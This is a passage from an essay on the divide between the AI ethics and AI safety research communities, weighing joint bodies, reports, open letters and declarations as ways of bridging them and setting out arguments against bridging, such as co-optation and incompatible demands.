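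Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities seem to have shifted, though. In the joint article, they quoted their earlier explanation of why they did not discuss self-improving AI much, but STABL now lists it as one of four research directions. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. These tests continue the purpose of the joint article, which promised further work on measures that would show which forecast was coming true. Progress in AI may have done more than the conversation to change their priorities.

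Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptics about sudden change, and they do not speak for all of AI ethics. None of the 11 points concerns discrimination, consent to the use of training data, or the people who label it. One point is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which Emily Bender, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, would be unlikely to sign. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it "untenable" to recognise AI's harms while making room for responsible use. They object to problems embedded in the systems, in the companies behind them and in governments those companies influence.

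People would learn much more about the divide between AI ethics and AI safety from a similar exercise between Bender and someone like Yudkowsky, but it would be much harder to arrange. Participants must be willing to spend days with their opponents and publish concessions, so the method works best for people who already respect each other.

### Shared bodies and statements

A joint organisation, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), can bring researchers from both fields together repeatedly. In the paper they presented at IASEAI, Roytburg and Miller called overcoming the divide "a defining challenge and opportunity" for its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the association as one attempt to create communities whose members understand both fields. They suggest joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review for the same purpose.

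It is too early to tell whether IASEAI has changed who works with whom. Someone could compare its participants' co-authors in the years before and after their first conference, and do the same over those years for similar researchers who never attended. Without that second group, a rise in joint papers might only mean that the conference attracted people who already wanted to cooperate.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, brings together experts from many countries to summarise research for governments. The first edition, published in January 2025, covers bias, privacy and effects on jobs as well as loss of control. Its senior advisers include Alondra Nelson, who had called the technical approach to safety inadequate. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is easier for people with opposing priorities to take part. They can each contribute evidence without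 discussing which problem should get funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement compartmentalised coexistence.

Public statements reach many more people but require less of them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban, lists losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity alongside extinction in its introduction.

The open letter gathered signatures quickly, reaching almost 65,000 by the end of October. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and right. The Future of Life Institute's publicity also quoted Prince Harry. But the total does not show how many signatories work in AI ethics. The experts the institute named first, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell,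 had also been warning about advanced AI for years.

The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers rejected the 2023 pause letter because it focused on future AI, and some in AI ethics would probably refuse to sign a call to ban superintelligence for the same reason. Such a ban also leaves out the recommendations in the letter that those researchers had supported. Kapoor and colleagues also object that such bans concentrate on slowing progress and neglect everything society could do to withstand powerful AI.

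A longer list of demands gives more people something to support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights. The unions had their own reasons to demand that AI not replace people. The shared declaration brings extinction-risk advocates closer to people who work on present-day harms, but endorsing it does not commit organisations to working together afterwards.

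A shared opponent can unite an even wider range of people. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a response to Anthropic's public offering in 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding" while racing to build AI that could escape human control. Its signatories include Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, the leading accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, and Rumman Chowdhury, who has long worked on algorithmic bias and auditing. Soares and Verdon could agree on what was wrong with Anthropic, but they would probably not agree on what it should do instead.

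### The case against bridging

Cooperation could make both fields less independent. If AI safety and AI ethics researchers adopt the same methods and tests, they will tend to miss the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis might dilute. They also think that confrontation can expose whose evidence researchers in a field take seriously and whose they ignore.

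If the two communities had drafted the pause letter together, it might have mentioned the data workers that Gebru and colleagues drew attention to in their hostile reply. But the drafters might instead have left those workers out to keep a technology executive's signature, and the people most likely to complain would then have signed the letter themselves.

Co-optation is a greater danger for AI ethics than for AI safety, because AI safety has richer donors. Suppose a foundation concerned mainly with catastrophe pays for a joint research centre. Even if the foundation never tells anyone what to think, ethics researchers who need salaries will learn from its choice of applications to propose projects on value alignment instead of warehouse surveillance. The centre would still produce papers with authors from both fields, so homophily would fall even though ethics researchers had dropped some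 of their own topics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a superficial form of cooperation, in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. The Future of Life Institute's newer language about unaccountable power could reflect a sincere change or be an example of this. Its grants and lobbying over the next few years will be better evidence than its declarations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would like neutral funding for joint work but do not say who should provide it.

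Trying to bridge the fields can also make people see agreement that does not exist. Roytburg and Miller, who want the fields to integrate, cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" and the founding of DAIR as signs of common ground. But DAIR's founder, Gebru, had publicly rejected the letter that called for the moratorium. Roytburg and Miller also argue that "a truly safe system must be just". But many safety researchers would call a government surveillance system robust and controllable if it never malfunctioned, resisted every attack and obeyed every order, and the people it watched would still have good reason to want it switched off.

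Some demands are incompatible. If a safety researcher wants to keep a powerful model's weights secret and an ethics researcher wants them public, a joint report can explain the conflict but cannot satisfy both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately excluded such cases when they looked for problems to bridge, so their study does not show how common they are.

Stix and Maas do not want the two communities to merge or ignore their differences, and they expect some projects to matter to only one side. Two groups that campaign for the same audit law can keep separate donors, journals and conferences, and go on criticising each other's research. They can also publish their remaining disagreements alongside the proposal, as the common-ground article did. A legislator would then know before the vote that one group wanted the power to stop training and the other wanted compensation for victims.
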